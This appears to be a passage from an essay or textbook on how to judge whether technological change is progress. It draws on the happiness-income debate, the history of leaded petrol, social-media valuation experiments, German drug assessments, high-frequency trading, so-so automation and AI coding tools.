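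In 2008, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, using surveys from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and that the relation fits the formula W = a + b ln(Y), where W is reported well-being, Y is income, and a and b are constants estimated from the surveys. The logarithm means that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, whether from £10,000 to £20,000 or from £50,000 to £100,000. The slope, b, was about the same between countries as between people within a country, which would be unexpected if only relative income mattered. They found no income level beyond which the gains stopped. Happiness in Japan had appeared flat partly because the survey's wording had changed. They accepted that Americans had not become happier.

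Easterlin answered that growth and happiness rise and fall together over booms and recessions, but that the link disappears over ten years or more. He and Kelsey O'Connor defended that position in 2020. A 2023 study by Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers settled a related dispute. Kahneman had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising at about $75,000 a year, while Killingsworth had found no such limit. The joint study found that happiness keeps rising with income for most Americans but levels off at around $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth or so.

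That study compares people at one time, so it cannot show whether a country becomes happier as its economy grows. Stevenson and Wolfers seem to have the stronger case about rich and poor countries, but the question of change over decades is still open, partly because someone who answered "seven out of ten" in 1970 may have meant something different by it from someone who gives the same answer today.

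The growth may still have been worthwhile even if Easterlin is right about the long run. Average happiness in a survey can stay the same while child deaths fall by half, because the survey covers only the living. Easterlin's objection is strongest for goods that people want mainly to keep up with others, and weakest for medicine and clean water.

### A cure for engine knock

Leaded petrol shows how the four choices work in practice, because people made all four badly and left a detailed record.

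In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of air and fuel before a spark lights it. Squeezing the mixture more gets more work out of each gallon, but beyond a certain point the fuel burns far too fast and the engine *knocks*, making a sound that alarms drivers and sometimes damaging the motor. Charles Kettering, General Motors' head of research, wanted to prevent knocking. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records him saying that cars got only about 5% of the energy out of their petrol, and that engines built for higher compression could be at least 50% more efficient.

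His laboratory first tried iodine, which stopped the knock at a concentration of 3% but was too scarce to sell. Aniline, an oily chemical used to make dyes, worked at 2% but was also scarce. In December 1921 the team tried tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead that dissolves in petrol. It worked at about one part in 1,300, which made it some forty times as powerful as anything they had tested before. Kovarik (2005) puts the cost at a penny a gallon in *Ethyl*, a history of the affair.

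The lead left deposits on the spark plugs, so the team added a bromine compound that carried the lead out through the exhaust.

Tetraethyl lead easily passes the test of whether it works better as an anti-knock additive. But drivers did not yet have most of the promised benefit. Kettering explained that manufacturers could not usefully redesign their engines until drivers could buy the new fuel everywhere.

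### The conference of May 1925

Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Men who handled the concentrated lead additive began to die, some after going violently insane. By Kovarik's count, the accidents at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey killed seven workers and put 33 in hospital, and men also died at plants belonging to DuPont and General Motors. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil owned, suspended sales on 5 May 1925. Two weeks later Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General, who had no power to ban the fuel, brought industry, labour and medical experts together in Washington for a day.

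Frank Howard of Standard Oil called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" that would make a gallon of petrol go 50% further, and perhaps twice as far. He argued that only facts, not fears, could justify giving it up. The facts about ordinary use looked reassuring, since drivers had already bought about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol, and health officials who interviewed filling-station workers in Ohio had found nobody ill.

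Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, responded by estimating how much lead a man would breathe in on New York's busy streets. The air there contained about one part carbon monoxide in 10,000, and he calculated that an engine burning leaded petrol would emit about 1.4 milligrams of lead with each litre of carbon monoxide. In ten hours a man breathes 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air, which on those streets would contain 0.4 to 0.5 litres of carbon monoxide and therefore at least half a milligram of lead. A standard estimate at the time was that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson assumed that all the lead left the engine, but he conceded that some would stick in the exhaust system.

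Joseph Aub of Harvard was more concerned about the total amount of lead. He estimated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would spread 50,000 tons of lead over the country every year. His estimate was about right, since the proposed dose contained roughly three grams of lead per gallon and Americans would soon be burning 15 billion gallons a year. Aub was not sure that the lead would poison anyone, but he wanted proof that it would not before sales resumed.

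An experiment by Robert Kehoe, the physiologist who worked with the Ethyl company, unintentionally supported the critics. He put leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs twice a week and left others untreated. The untreated animals contained as much lead as the treated ones, because dust from old cans of tetraethyl lead stored in the same room had reached them all. Kehoe admitted that this had spoiled the experiment. Henderson said he would expect the same result wherever people left lead lying about.

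Kehoe defended the fuel as a way to conserve petroleum, but he did not plead for industrial progress, which he considered "not synonymous with human progress at all". The conference unanimously asked for a committee of seven experts and endorsed suspending sales in the meantime.

The committee compared workers exposed to leaded petrol with workers who were not. Its report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), found "no good grounds" for prohibiting the petrol, provided its sale and use were properly regulated. The committee warned that it had studied few people for a short time, and that longer exposure might still cause poisoning or chronic disease. It insisted that the investigation must not lapse. According to Kovarik, the investigation did lapse, and for the next forty years nearly all research on the question came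 from Kehoe's laboratory, with funding from the lead industry.

### What a careful judge could have concluded in 1925

Death, insanity and paralysis make a life worse on all four theories of well-being, so people could condemn what had happened in the factories without relying on any of them. Drivers' liking for the fuel was weak evidence that it made lives better, because they enjoyed the extra power without knowing what came out of the exhaust.

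People already disagreed about whose lives to count. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau put the number of chauffeurs, carters, garage hands and filling-station workers at about 767,000. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard authority on industrial poisons, said that an employer might control lead inside a factory, but nobody could control it across a whole country. Yet the committee based its conclusion on adult workers. Anyone judging the development at the time could have asked how the same air would affect children or invalids.

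The choice of baseline mattered most. Howard and Kettering compared leaded petrol with untreated petrol, and by that comparison it saved a lot of fuel. Thomas Midgley, who led the work in Kettering's laboratory, told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. Kovarik shows from the companies' own papers that they knew of alternatives. Petrol containing 10–20% alcohol resisted knock equally well, and about two dozen other industrial nations used such blends, according to a US Commerce Department report printed a week before the conference. Standard Oil itself sold petrol mixed with benzol, a coal product that is mostly benzene, and Howard wrote to Kettering a few months later that these blends matched or beat the leaded fuel. Better refining was also on its way.

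Kovarik is arguing for one side, and the alternatives to lead had drawbacks too. Benzol is a cumulative poison, as Howard himself told the conference. Putting 10% alcohol into 15 billion gallons of fuel would have taken 1.5 billion gallons of alcohol a year, and the country had just closed its breweries and distilleries. But lead's advantage over an alcohol blend was mainly that it was cheaper and easier to supply, which falls well short of Howard's description of it as a gift of God. Hamilton cited a precedent from the First World War, when Britain found a substitute for a toxic varnish on its fighter planes after 12 deaths, although it badly needed the planes.

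A short study that found no poisoning was also weak evidence of safety, because every expert knew that lead builds up in the body, and the fuel had been on sale for just over two years. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health and later one of the seven, told the conference that people who worked with lead suffered vague ill health, which doctors tended to overlook, much more often than recognisable poisoning.

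None of this proved that leaded petrol would harm the public. The two sides disagreed over whether industry had to show that a new substance was safe or health experts had to show that it was dangerous. *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) presents this as one of the central questions in the controversy. A careful judge in 1925 did not have to settle it in general. The evidence supported a verdict of "not shown to be progress", together with a proper trial of the alternatives and a long study of the people most exposed. The seven experts said something close to this in their caveats, but within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

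### What only later evidence showed

No one in 1925 could have known that small amounts of lead lower children's intelligence. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence to 1979. In the early 1970s, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, many public health specialists still doubted that removing lead from petrol was worth the effort and feared that it would draw money away from tackling lead paint. At the time, doctors worried only about children with at least 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which visible symptoms usually begin.

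The first big correction was to the baseline. Kehoe had found lead in almost everyone he tested and concluded that it was natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Earlier scientists had mistaken lead pollution for natural levels, partly because lead from their own laboratories got into their samples. Like his guinea pigs, the people Kehoe considered normal were a comparison group that had already taken in lead.

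Tests of American children between 1976 and 1980 showed the size of the error. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8% of those aged six months to five years had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The estimated pre-industrial level was 0.016, less than a three-hundredth of that.

In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured the lead in the teeth of children who had no symptoms of poisoning. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* recounts that those with more lead did worse on tests of intelligence, language and classroom behaviour. Such studies can't rule out every other cause, because poor children often live with more lead and have other disadvantages. But researchers in many countries found the same pattern, and a 1990 analysis that pooled twelve later studies confirmed it.

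Later work also undermined the argument that dilution made the fuel safe. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites an estimate that a child loses 7.4 IQ points as blood lead rises from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, but only another 2.5 points between 10 and 30. On those figures, one child at 30 loses 9.9 points, while three children at 10 lose a total of 22.2. Spreading the lead across many people could therefore do more total harm than concentrating it in a few.

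The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, and leaded petrol was off the market by 1986. Europe had banned it by 2000. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that Shanghai phased it out in 1997, and that within a year the share of the city's children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8% to 25.7%. *Potential Health Risks of Lead Exposure from Early Life through Later Life* describes China's national ban in July 2000 and a 2002 summit in South Africa where governments agreed to phase out leaded petrol worldwide.

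*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports a 2022 estimate by McFarland and colleagues that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the combined IQ of Americans then living by about 824 million points. That is roughly 2.6 points per person, though the loss was far from evenly shared. More than 170 million of those alive in 2015 had childhood lead levels above the point that concerned doctors. The total is based on other estimates and would change with the assumed IQ loss per microgram.

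To apply the Kaldor-Hicks test to leaded petrol, someone would have to put a price on each IQ point lost. At only $1,000 each, the 824 million lost points come to $824 billion. The gain to weigh against this loss depends on the baseline. Compared with untreated petrol, the gain is all the fuel that better engines saved over half a century, but compared with an alcohol blend, it is only what drivers saved by using the cheaper additive.

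The theories of well-being lead to the same judgement about the dying factory workers but to different judgements about the children. An adult who lost three IQ points at the age of four cannot remember being quicker, may be as cheerful as anyone else, and may have wanted petrol only to be cheap. A happiness survey or a record of what motorists bought would probably have missed the damage entirely. Someone using Sen's capabilities or an objective list would notice it, because they would ask what those children could have learned and done.

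## Recognise change that improves nothing

*Change without improvement* means a development that people adopt and that alters what they do, but that makes nothing better by the standard used. People buy the new thing, learn to use it and arrange their work around it, but it doesn't improve what they bought it to improve. Leaded petrol was different because it stopped engines knocking, though it harmed millions of people. Other developments spread just as widely without doing much good or harm.

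It is surprisingly hard to prove that a technological change improves nothing, though candidates are easy to think of. Some people think there are no such changes, because nobody would keep using something that did them no good.

### Is there any such thing?

Almost every development makes something better by some standard. The 1,800-watt vacuum cleaner helped its manufacturer's sales, and a kitchen gadget that is never used still pleased the person who got it for Christmas. It seems to follow that every development improves something.

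The same argument also works in reverse, because almost every development makes something worse by some standard. Penicillin, for example, reduced undertakers' business. If people can choose the standard after seeing the results, they can call anything progress or regress. The narrower claim worth testing is that a development was not an improvement by the standard, group of people and baseline that the judge chose before looking at the results.

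Whether a technology is an improvement depends on who uses it as much as on the standard for judging it, so the same machine can be an improvement in one country and nearly useless in another. Economists use the term "inappropriate technology" for advanced techniques that don't suit conditions in developing countries and so raise productivity less there (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026, *Technology and Economic Development*).

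Researchers sometimes defend a useless development by saying that people learn from it. A chemist whose drug fails knows not to try that molecule again, and anyone who judges progress by knowledge ought to count that as a gain. But it justifies the research and not the product, because a patient who takes a pill no better than the old one doesn't benefit from what the chemist learned. The gain also depends on someone running a test that could reveal the failure, and German assessors of new drugs found that companies often skip that test. Even a real lesson has to be compared with what researchers might have learned by spending the same money on something else.

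Economists raise a harder objection. They usually infer what people want from what they choose, a method they call *revealed preference*. On this view, if a woman pays for something and keeps using it, she must prefer having it, and an outsider who calls it useless is only putting his own taste above hers. This is a useful warning against snobbery, since many critics have dismissed things that other people had good reasons to like.

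But people choose based on what they believe, and a patient can rarely tell whether a new pill works better than the old one. People also don't always take up things that would benefit them. Acemoglu and colleagues cite experiments in western Kenya, where farmers passed up fertiliser that looked profitable but bought it when offered free delivery for a short time just after the harvest. If timing and a small discount can determine whether farmers adopt a good technology, they can presumably do the same for a poor one.

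A further difficulty remains even when everyone is well informed. A person deciding whether to join a social media platform chooses between joining and staying off it in a world where other people already use it. When n other people use the platform, let u(n) be how well off she is if she joins and v(n) how well off she is if she doesn't.

She joins if u(n) > v(n).

The platform has made her better off only if u(n) > v(0).

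Here v(0) is the value of her life with no platform. If non-users miss out on more as the platform grows, v(n) falls, and she may join a platform that has left her worse off than before it existed. Her choice shows only that the first inequality holds.

### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks of TikTok and Instagram (the number of students comes from the team's later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, 2026).

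The team used real money to discourage careless answers. A student said how much someone would have to pay her to switch off her account for four weeks. She knew that the experimenters would later draw a sum at random and offer it to her only if it was at least as much as she had asked for. If she exaggerated, she might miss an offer she would have been glad to take.

The students then valued the same four weeks under different conditions. In one, the experimenters would also ask the other participants at the university to switch off, and some presumably would. In another, all the participants on campus would switch off together. The table gives the average value of keeping the platform, so a negative value means students would pay to get rid of it.

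| Condition | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, if everyone else stays on | +$55 | +$47 |
| Users, if some of the others leave | +$39 | +$37 |
| Users, if the whole group would leave together | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users and non-users, if the whole group would leave together | −$43 | −$9 |

From the first row alone, an economist would conclude that TikTok was worth $55 a month to the average user. The third row covers the same app and the same four weeks but uses a different baseline. On these averages, u(n) − v(n) = 55 and u(n) − v(0) = −24. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives v(0) − v(n) = 79, which means a user would value being off TikTok about $79 more if everyone else was off it too. For Instagram the difference is $53.

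Bursztyn and colleagues asked TikTok and Instagram users who wanted the platform switched off for everyone why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the main reason given by 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83% would pay to have it switched off around them.

The two measures rank TikTok and Instagram in opposite orders. By the money measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off without the platform. Asked directly whether they would prefer to live in a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. People may well pay for a month without something they would not want to abolish. The participants were students, whose social lives depend unusually heavily on what the rest of the campus is doing, and a campus-wide switch-off would not have reached their friends elsewhere.

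The team included a maps app as a comparison, and only 5% of students wanted a world without it. Adoption seems to be good enough evidence of benefit for maps, because a person without the app is hardly worse off when her neighbour has it. It is weaker evidence when one person's use makes it harder for others to abstain.

Judged by users' own preferences, TikTok on these campuses looks like regress. Instagram, at −$6, is close enough to zero that one might call it change without improvement.

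### Four ways to end up where you started

A development can fail to improve anything because it has no added effect, because rivals' gains cancel out, because people change their behaviour, or because some people gain only what others lose. Taxis in an imaginary town illustrate each case.

| Form | Development | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added effect | A taxi firm buys new dispatch software | Minutes a passenger waits | Passengers wait eight minutes, as they did before |
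| Gains that cancel between rivals | Both taxi firms put bright signs on their cars | Fares per firm | Either firm alone would gain 50 fares a week from the other, but with both signs neither gains any |
| Gains offset by changed behaviour | The council widens the main road | Minutes per journey | Journeys fall from 20 minutes to 15, so more people drive, and journeys return to 20 |
| Gains for some paid for by others | A new meter rounds every fare up | Money held by drivers and passengers together | Drivers gain £500 a week and passengers lose £500 |

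The software never helped anyone, but the signs, the road and the meter each benefit somebody at some point. That is why people adopt them, and why the wrong test makes them look like improvements. A researcher who compares a taxi firm that has the sign with one that doesn't will find a large, real difference. To discover that the signs achieve nothing overall, she has to compare the town when both firms have them with the town when neither does. For the road, she has to come back after drivers have had time to adjust. For the meter, she has to ask the passengers as well as the drivers.

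People most often misjudge cases where changed behaviour cancels the expected gain, because the new behaviour may itself be worth having. A wider road that fills with new traffic doesn't shorten anyone's journey, but it lets more people travel. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would not save Britain coal, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. The engines failed as a way to save coal but succeeded in letting people do much more work.

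The meter fails the Kaldor-Hicks test because its net gain is £500 − £500 = £0. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might still approve of it if the drivers were much poorer than their passengers.

A change that improves nothing counts as regress if the standard includes its costs. If each firm pays £2,000 for signs that leave the number of fares unchanged, the firms' profits fall. One person can therefore call the signs pointless and another call them harmful without disagreeing about any fact. People also easily confuse a development that has no effect with one whose effect nobody has measured. If nobody times the cars, the town doesn't know whether its new software works and may be tempted to assume whichever answer it prefers.

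### New drugs and the treatment they replace

The German health insurance system constantly has to deal with this last confusion. Since 2011, a company launching a drug with a new active ingredient has had to show that the drug has an added benefit over an appropriate existing treatment. *Frühe Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln* (2026), a review by the drug commission of the German medical profession (AkdÄ), explains that the company sets the price for the first six months. After that, insurers pay a price that they negotiate based partly on the official decision about the drug's benefit. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assesses the evidence for the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which makes that decision.

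In *New drugs* (2019), Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser, who all worked at IQWiG, reviewed its 216 drug assessments from 2011 to 2017. Of these, 152 covered newly developed drugs and 64 covered new uses of existing drugs, according to Scientific American's *Are Pricey New Drugs Better Than Old Ones?* Mezher (2019) reports in *German Study Finds Most New Drugs Fail to Improve on Standard of Care* that IQWiG found no proof of added benefit in 125 cases (58%). It found a major or considerable added benefit in 54 (25%), a minor or unquantifiable one in 35 (16%), and less benefit than standard care in two.

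Those 125 are tempting as evidence that most new drugs are no better than old ones. But Wieseler told Scientific American that the verdict "doesn't mean we are sure there's no added benefit". Only the reasons behind each verdict can show how many drugs really belong in the category, and *Most New Drugs Show No Evidence of Added Benefit*, a news report on the review, sets them out:

- For 64 drugs there was no study against an active treatment at all.
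- For 42 there was a study, but it used an unsuitable comparison, such as the wrong dose of the older drug.
- For 19 there was a study against the right treatment, and the new drug showed no advantage.

So 106 of the 216 drugs, almost half, were "not yet known". Only 19, or about 9%, had been properly compared with the older treatment and not found to be better, and even those may not all be equal to it. Suppose a trial estimates that a new drug cures 1% more patients, but the margin of error runs from 9% fewer to 11% more. The trial can't rule out a large difference in either direction, so it hasn't shown that the drugs are equally good. If the margin ran from 1% fewer to 3% more, and doctors had agreed beforehand that any difference under 5% was too small to matter, they could reasonably say that the new drug had no added effect.

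Companies leave out the comparison because European regulators license a medicine for its safety, quality and efficacy, and don't require it to beat existing treatments. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis piece on added benefit of new drugs*, Gillies O'Bryan-Tear, a pharmaceutical physician who declared that he had worked on getting medicines approved, complained that readers might take "no added benefit" to mean that the drugs don't work, although they do work compared with nothing. He also thought the review too dismissive of cancer trials that lacked data on deaths, and pointed out that the first study of rituximab, a highly effective lymphoma drug, had no comparison group. Ken Paterson, who once chaired the equivalent Scottish body, said it was "completely true" that most new medicines offer little or nothing beyond existing ones, or help only some groups of patients.

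A drug's grade for added benefit also depends on who grades it. Mezher reports that the G-BA, after hearing comments on the same 216 assessments, found no added benefit in 115 cases, ten fewer than IQWiG. It gave only one drug the top grade, major added benefit. IQWiG had given that grade to 21, according to the journal's correction to *New drugs*.

More recent figures look similar or slightly worse. AkdÄ reports that the G-BA found no proven added benefit in 46% of its 1,238 procedures from 2011 to 2025, and less benefit in six. (The verdicts in its chart add up to 1,194, which would make the share 48%.) AkdÄ counts only the best verdict in each procedure, so a drug that helps one group of patients and fails to help three others counts as a success. The German association of research-based drug companies (vfa) counts procedures the same way in *AMNOG in 10 Zahlen* (2025), and reports that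 the share with no proven added benefit rose from 48% in 2011–2022 to 58% in 2023–2024.

According to the same report, the G-BA rated 43% of individual drugs "just as good" as the existing treatment (translated from German). This is the opposite of the mistake O'Bryan-Tear worried about. A missing comparison shows neither that a drug is as good as the old one nor that it is useless.

In *Fifteen Years of German HTA (AMNOG)*, Tomeczkowski, Müller and colleagues analysed assessments up to July 2026 and found that the share without added benefit was about 53% until 2019 and 64% since. Most of these researchers work for drug companies or their association, and they argue that the rise is mostly due to evidence that companies could not produce or that assessors would not accept. Where the drug had to compete with whatever treatment suited each patient, only 14% of findings of no added benefit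 came from accepted evidence that failed to show enough effect. That is close to Wieseler's 19 out of 125, or 15%. IQWiG's staff and the industry therefore seem to agree that most of these drugs are unproven because usable evidence is lacking. As a remedy, Wieseler's team wants compulsory comparisons, while the industry group wants standards that companies can meet for small groups of patients.

Tomeczkowski and colleagues also found that the baseline had a large effect. The share of assessments that ended without proof of added benefit was 39% when the alternative was supportive care or watching the patient, and 66% when it was an active treatment.

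Some verdicts become more favourable as evidence comes in. *Critical analysis of the prescription and evaluation of protein kinase inhibitors*, a German study of a family of cancer drugs, compared the drugs' first assessments with those in force in 2020 and found fewer verdicts of no added benefit among the later ones, partly because long-term data are often missing at launch. The drug companies' association says that more than 140 assessed drugs later became the treatment newer drugs had to compete with, and that two thirds of them were first rated as having an unproven, unquantifiable or minor benefit. The assessors may have underrated those drugs, or doctors may simply have got used to prescribing them, and we can't tell which from their adoption.

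Larger trials before launch would reveal more about a new drug. Stephen Evans, an epidemiologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, said they would make drugs more expensive and delay them, which might or might not be worth it. The current system avoids some of that expense and delay, but patients may take a drug for years without anyone learning whether the older one would have worked better for them.

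### Five millionths of a second

It can be hard to establish that a development has no added effect, as new drugs show. Financial trading provides much clearer evidence of gains that cancel each other out, because rivals compete for the same prize and an exchange's computers record every attempt to win it.

Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell a share at £10.00. The price of a closely related asset jumps in Chicago, and the share is now worth £10.01. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy at the old price, and the exchange acts on whichever message it processes first. Traders call this *latency arbitrage*, latency being the delay before a message takes effect. The winner only needs to be faster than the others, not better informed, because they may all have seen the news at the same moment.

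Trading firms have spent heavily to trade faster. They have built microwave links between markets, laid cables under oceans and rented space for their computers next to the exchange's own. In about a decade, they went from competing over thousandths of a second to competing over millionths and even billionths.

A hypothetical example shows why they keep going. Two firms share £10,000 a day from these races. A faster link costs £2,000 a day, and a firm wins every race if it has one and its rival does not. The table shows what one firm earns after paying for any link.

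| | Rival keeps its old link | Rival buys the faster link |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its old link | £5,000 | £0 |
| Firm buys the faster link | £8,000 | £3,000 |

Each firm earns more by buying, whatever its rival does, so both buy. Each then earns £3,000 a day instead of £5,000. They still split the races equally, but they now pay £4,000 a day between them, and neither can stop alone without earning even less.

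Researchers found it hard to measure real races between trading firms because ordinary market data contain only successful orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used British regulatory powers to obtain the full record of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy and cancel. The data covered the 350 largest British listed companies for nine weeks in autumn 2015. They contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a summary by the American economic research organisation NBER.

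The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. With margins that small, random delays inside the exchange's computers could change the result, and about 4% of the time the winning message had arrived after the first losing one. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in those shares.

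An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that all such races in the world's share markets are worth about $5 billion a year. Much of that money comes from other investors. The six most active firms won 82% of the races, often by taking up outdated offers from other firms. Anyone who posts offers has to cover the risk of such losses, so they offer everybody slightly worse prices. The researchers put the cost at roughly £5 on every £100,000 traded outside the races. They calculate that eliminating these races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

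The races help to bring prices into line across markets. But prices would come into line almost as soon if the winner took 100 millionths of a second instead of 10, and savers probably wouldn't notice the difference. Budish and two colleagues had earlier suggested that an exchange could hold frequent auctions, collecting all the orders that arrived in a short interval and processing them together, so that arriving a few millionths of a second earlier brought no advantage.

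Aquilina and colleagues accept that replacing people on trading floors with computers made trading measurably cheaper, with most of the fall apparently coming between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Today's markets therefore count as progress when compared with the trading floors of 1990. But to find out what the latest satellite link added, a judge should compare it with last year's cable. The judge would probably conclude that the rival firms had spent more money and ended up in the same positions relative to one another.

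The $5 billion figure is the least certain, because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data on one exchange to the whole world. Some of the money firms spend on speed pays engineers, whose work may be partly useful elsewhere. But that counts as a benefit of the race only if the engineers would not otherwise have done something more useful.

### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation *so-so* when it is just good enough for firms to adopt but barely cheaper or more productive than the workers it replaces. Such automation is the most likely to benefit some people at others' expense, though the idea depends on a particular account of how machines affect jobs.

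In that account, automation both reduces and increases the demand for workers. When machines take over tasks that people used to do, firms need fewer people for those tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *displacement effect*. But if machines make production much cheaper, prices fall or incomes rise, people buy more, and firms need more workers for the tasks that machines still can't do. This is the *productivity effect*. A so-so machine displaces as many people as a brilliant one but has a very small productivity effect.

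Suppose a supermarket pays £12 for an hour of a cashier's work, and a self-service till can do the same work for £11.50. The till would save the supermarket 50p an hour, so it buys one. If the cashier finds another job at £11.50, she loses 50p an hour, which cancels the supermarket's gain. If the best job she can find pays £9, she loses £3, and she and the supermarket together are £2.50 an hour worse off. A till that did the work for £2 would save £10 an hour, at least £7 more than the cashier would lose in either case.

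The cashier loses her job with either till. The tills differ in how much the rest of society gains, so counting lost jobs is a poor way to judge a machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry more about mediocre technologies than about brilliant ones.

Taxes can make a so-so machine look better than it is. If £1 of the cashier's £12 is a payroll tax, her work uses £11 worth of resources, and a till at £11.50 uses more to do the same job. The supermarket still saves 50p, but the government loses £1. The supermarket's accounts also leave out the work of customers, who now scan their own shopping unpaid. Some of them like it because the queue is shorter, and a fair judge would count that benefit as well as the unpaid work.

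A so-so machine can improve. The first tills may save 50p an hour and their successors £5, and the successors might never have been built if nobody had bought the first ones. So stopping the early tills could have been a mistake even if they were change without improvement.

### More code, about the same use

AI tools for programmers offer an unusually direct test of how much a gain at one stage of work improves later stages, because programmers' work leaves a record at each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with records of when each one used AI. It used a *matched event study*, which follows people before and after they start using a tool and compares them with similar people who haven't.

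They counted *commits*, the batches of changes that a programmer saves to a project. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. Interactive agents, which write code on request, brought the cumulative rise to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. A developer who used to make 10 commits a week would now make 28.

The effect had shrunk by the time software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues report that commits rose 180%, but the number of projects rose 50% and actual releases only 30%. They also found that in four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps had risen moderately and total usage had not risen.

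The researchers attribute this to *weak links*, stages of the work that still depend on people and slow down the rest. For instance, somebody has to decide what to build and check that it works. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is very low.

A standard economic formula for combining two inputs shows how severe the limit can be. Let A be AI effort and H human effort, with equal weights:

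Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output and σ is the elasticity, with σ = 0.25 giving ρ = −3. If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Raising A to 2.8 while H stays at 1 gives Y = (½ × 0.046 + ½)^(−1/3), or about 1.24, so nearly tripling the AI effort raises output by about 24%. Even unlimited AI effort could raise it by only about 26%, because the human half of the work hasn't changed. The equal weights are an assumption, but the example shows how a very large gain at one stage can lead to a modest one at the end.

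*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports a much smaller effect on code itself. It describes a study of over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. The researchers estimate that AI wrote 29% of Python functions (self-contained pieces of a program in the language Python) in the United States, and that this raised the quarterly number of code contributions by 3.6%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one from Demirer's team, who measured what happened to developers who took up particular tools.

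The number of commits, like the number of watts, can rise without any gain in output. A programmer can save the same work as one large commit or ten small ones, so an agent that works in small steps will push up the count. If commits rise to 2.8 times their old level and releases to 1.3 times, each release takes, on average, more than twice as many commits as before. The releases may be better, or much of the work may be wasted, and the totals don't show which.

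It would be wrong to conclude that the tools improved nothing. Releases rose by 30%, which is an improvement by that standard, and a programmer who finishes early and goes home has gained free time that app marketplaces don't record. Total app usage did not rise, but usage is a poor measure of benefit. People have only so many hours for apps, so developers who all produce more may be competing for the same attention, as the two taxi firms did with their signs. But someone who switches to a better app for the same half-hour a day is better off, even though total usage stays the same. Demirer and colleagues say that "thus far" the gains have translated only partially into software that people use, and new apps may need time to find users. Settling the question would require measuring whether people now get more of what they wanted from their software, which is harder than counting commits.

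## Judge when people disagree about the goal

If people want opposite things, you can't judge a development by whether it gives people more of what they want. Suppose a valley has 1,000 households, 400 of which have reliable electricity. A dam would raise that number to 900. It would also flood the last wild stretch of the river and the road to the church, reducing the share of residents who regularly attend church from 50% to 30%.

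Under most theories of human well-being, the dam is probably an improvement. David Graber, a biologist who valued a wild planet above human happiness, would call it regress. So would a Lutheran quoted in The Roots of Progress, who judges a society mainly by the share of its people who are baptised and go to church regularly.

### What a judge can do first

Part of the conflict may disappear without anyone changing their mind. If the builders add a new road to the church, the Lutheran may no longer object, and the argument would then be only about the river.

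Where disagreement remains, a judge can report the effects separately. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP 2017) accepts that there are many basic values and proposes turning them into concrete indicators for each policy area. It concedes that any indicator is narrower than the aim behind it, and it leaves trade-offs between the aims to "an intelligent conversation". For the valley, the judge would give separate figures for homes, wild river and churchgoers, with no total. The effect on the river would then not be hidden in a single score, but the residents would still have to decide on the trade-offs.

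Such a conversation assumes that everyone is willing to make trade-offs. Foreman, in *Lose the Wilderness, and Nature No Longer Reigns*, defends wilderness for its own sake and attacks fellow environmentalists for accepting felled forests and new roads to look moderate. He co-founded Earth First!, whose slogan rejects any compromise. Someone who thinks like that would not give up the river for any number of connected homes.

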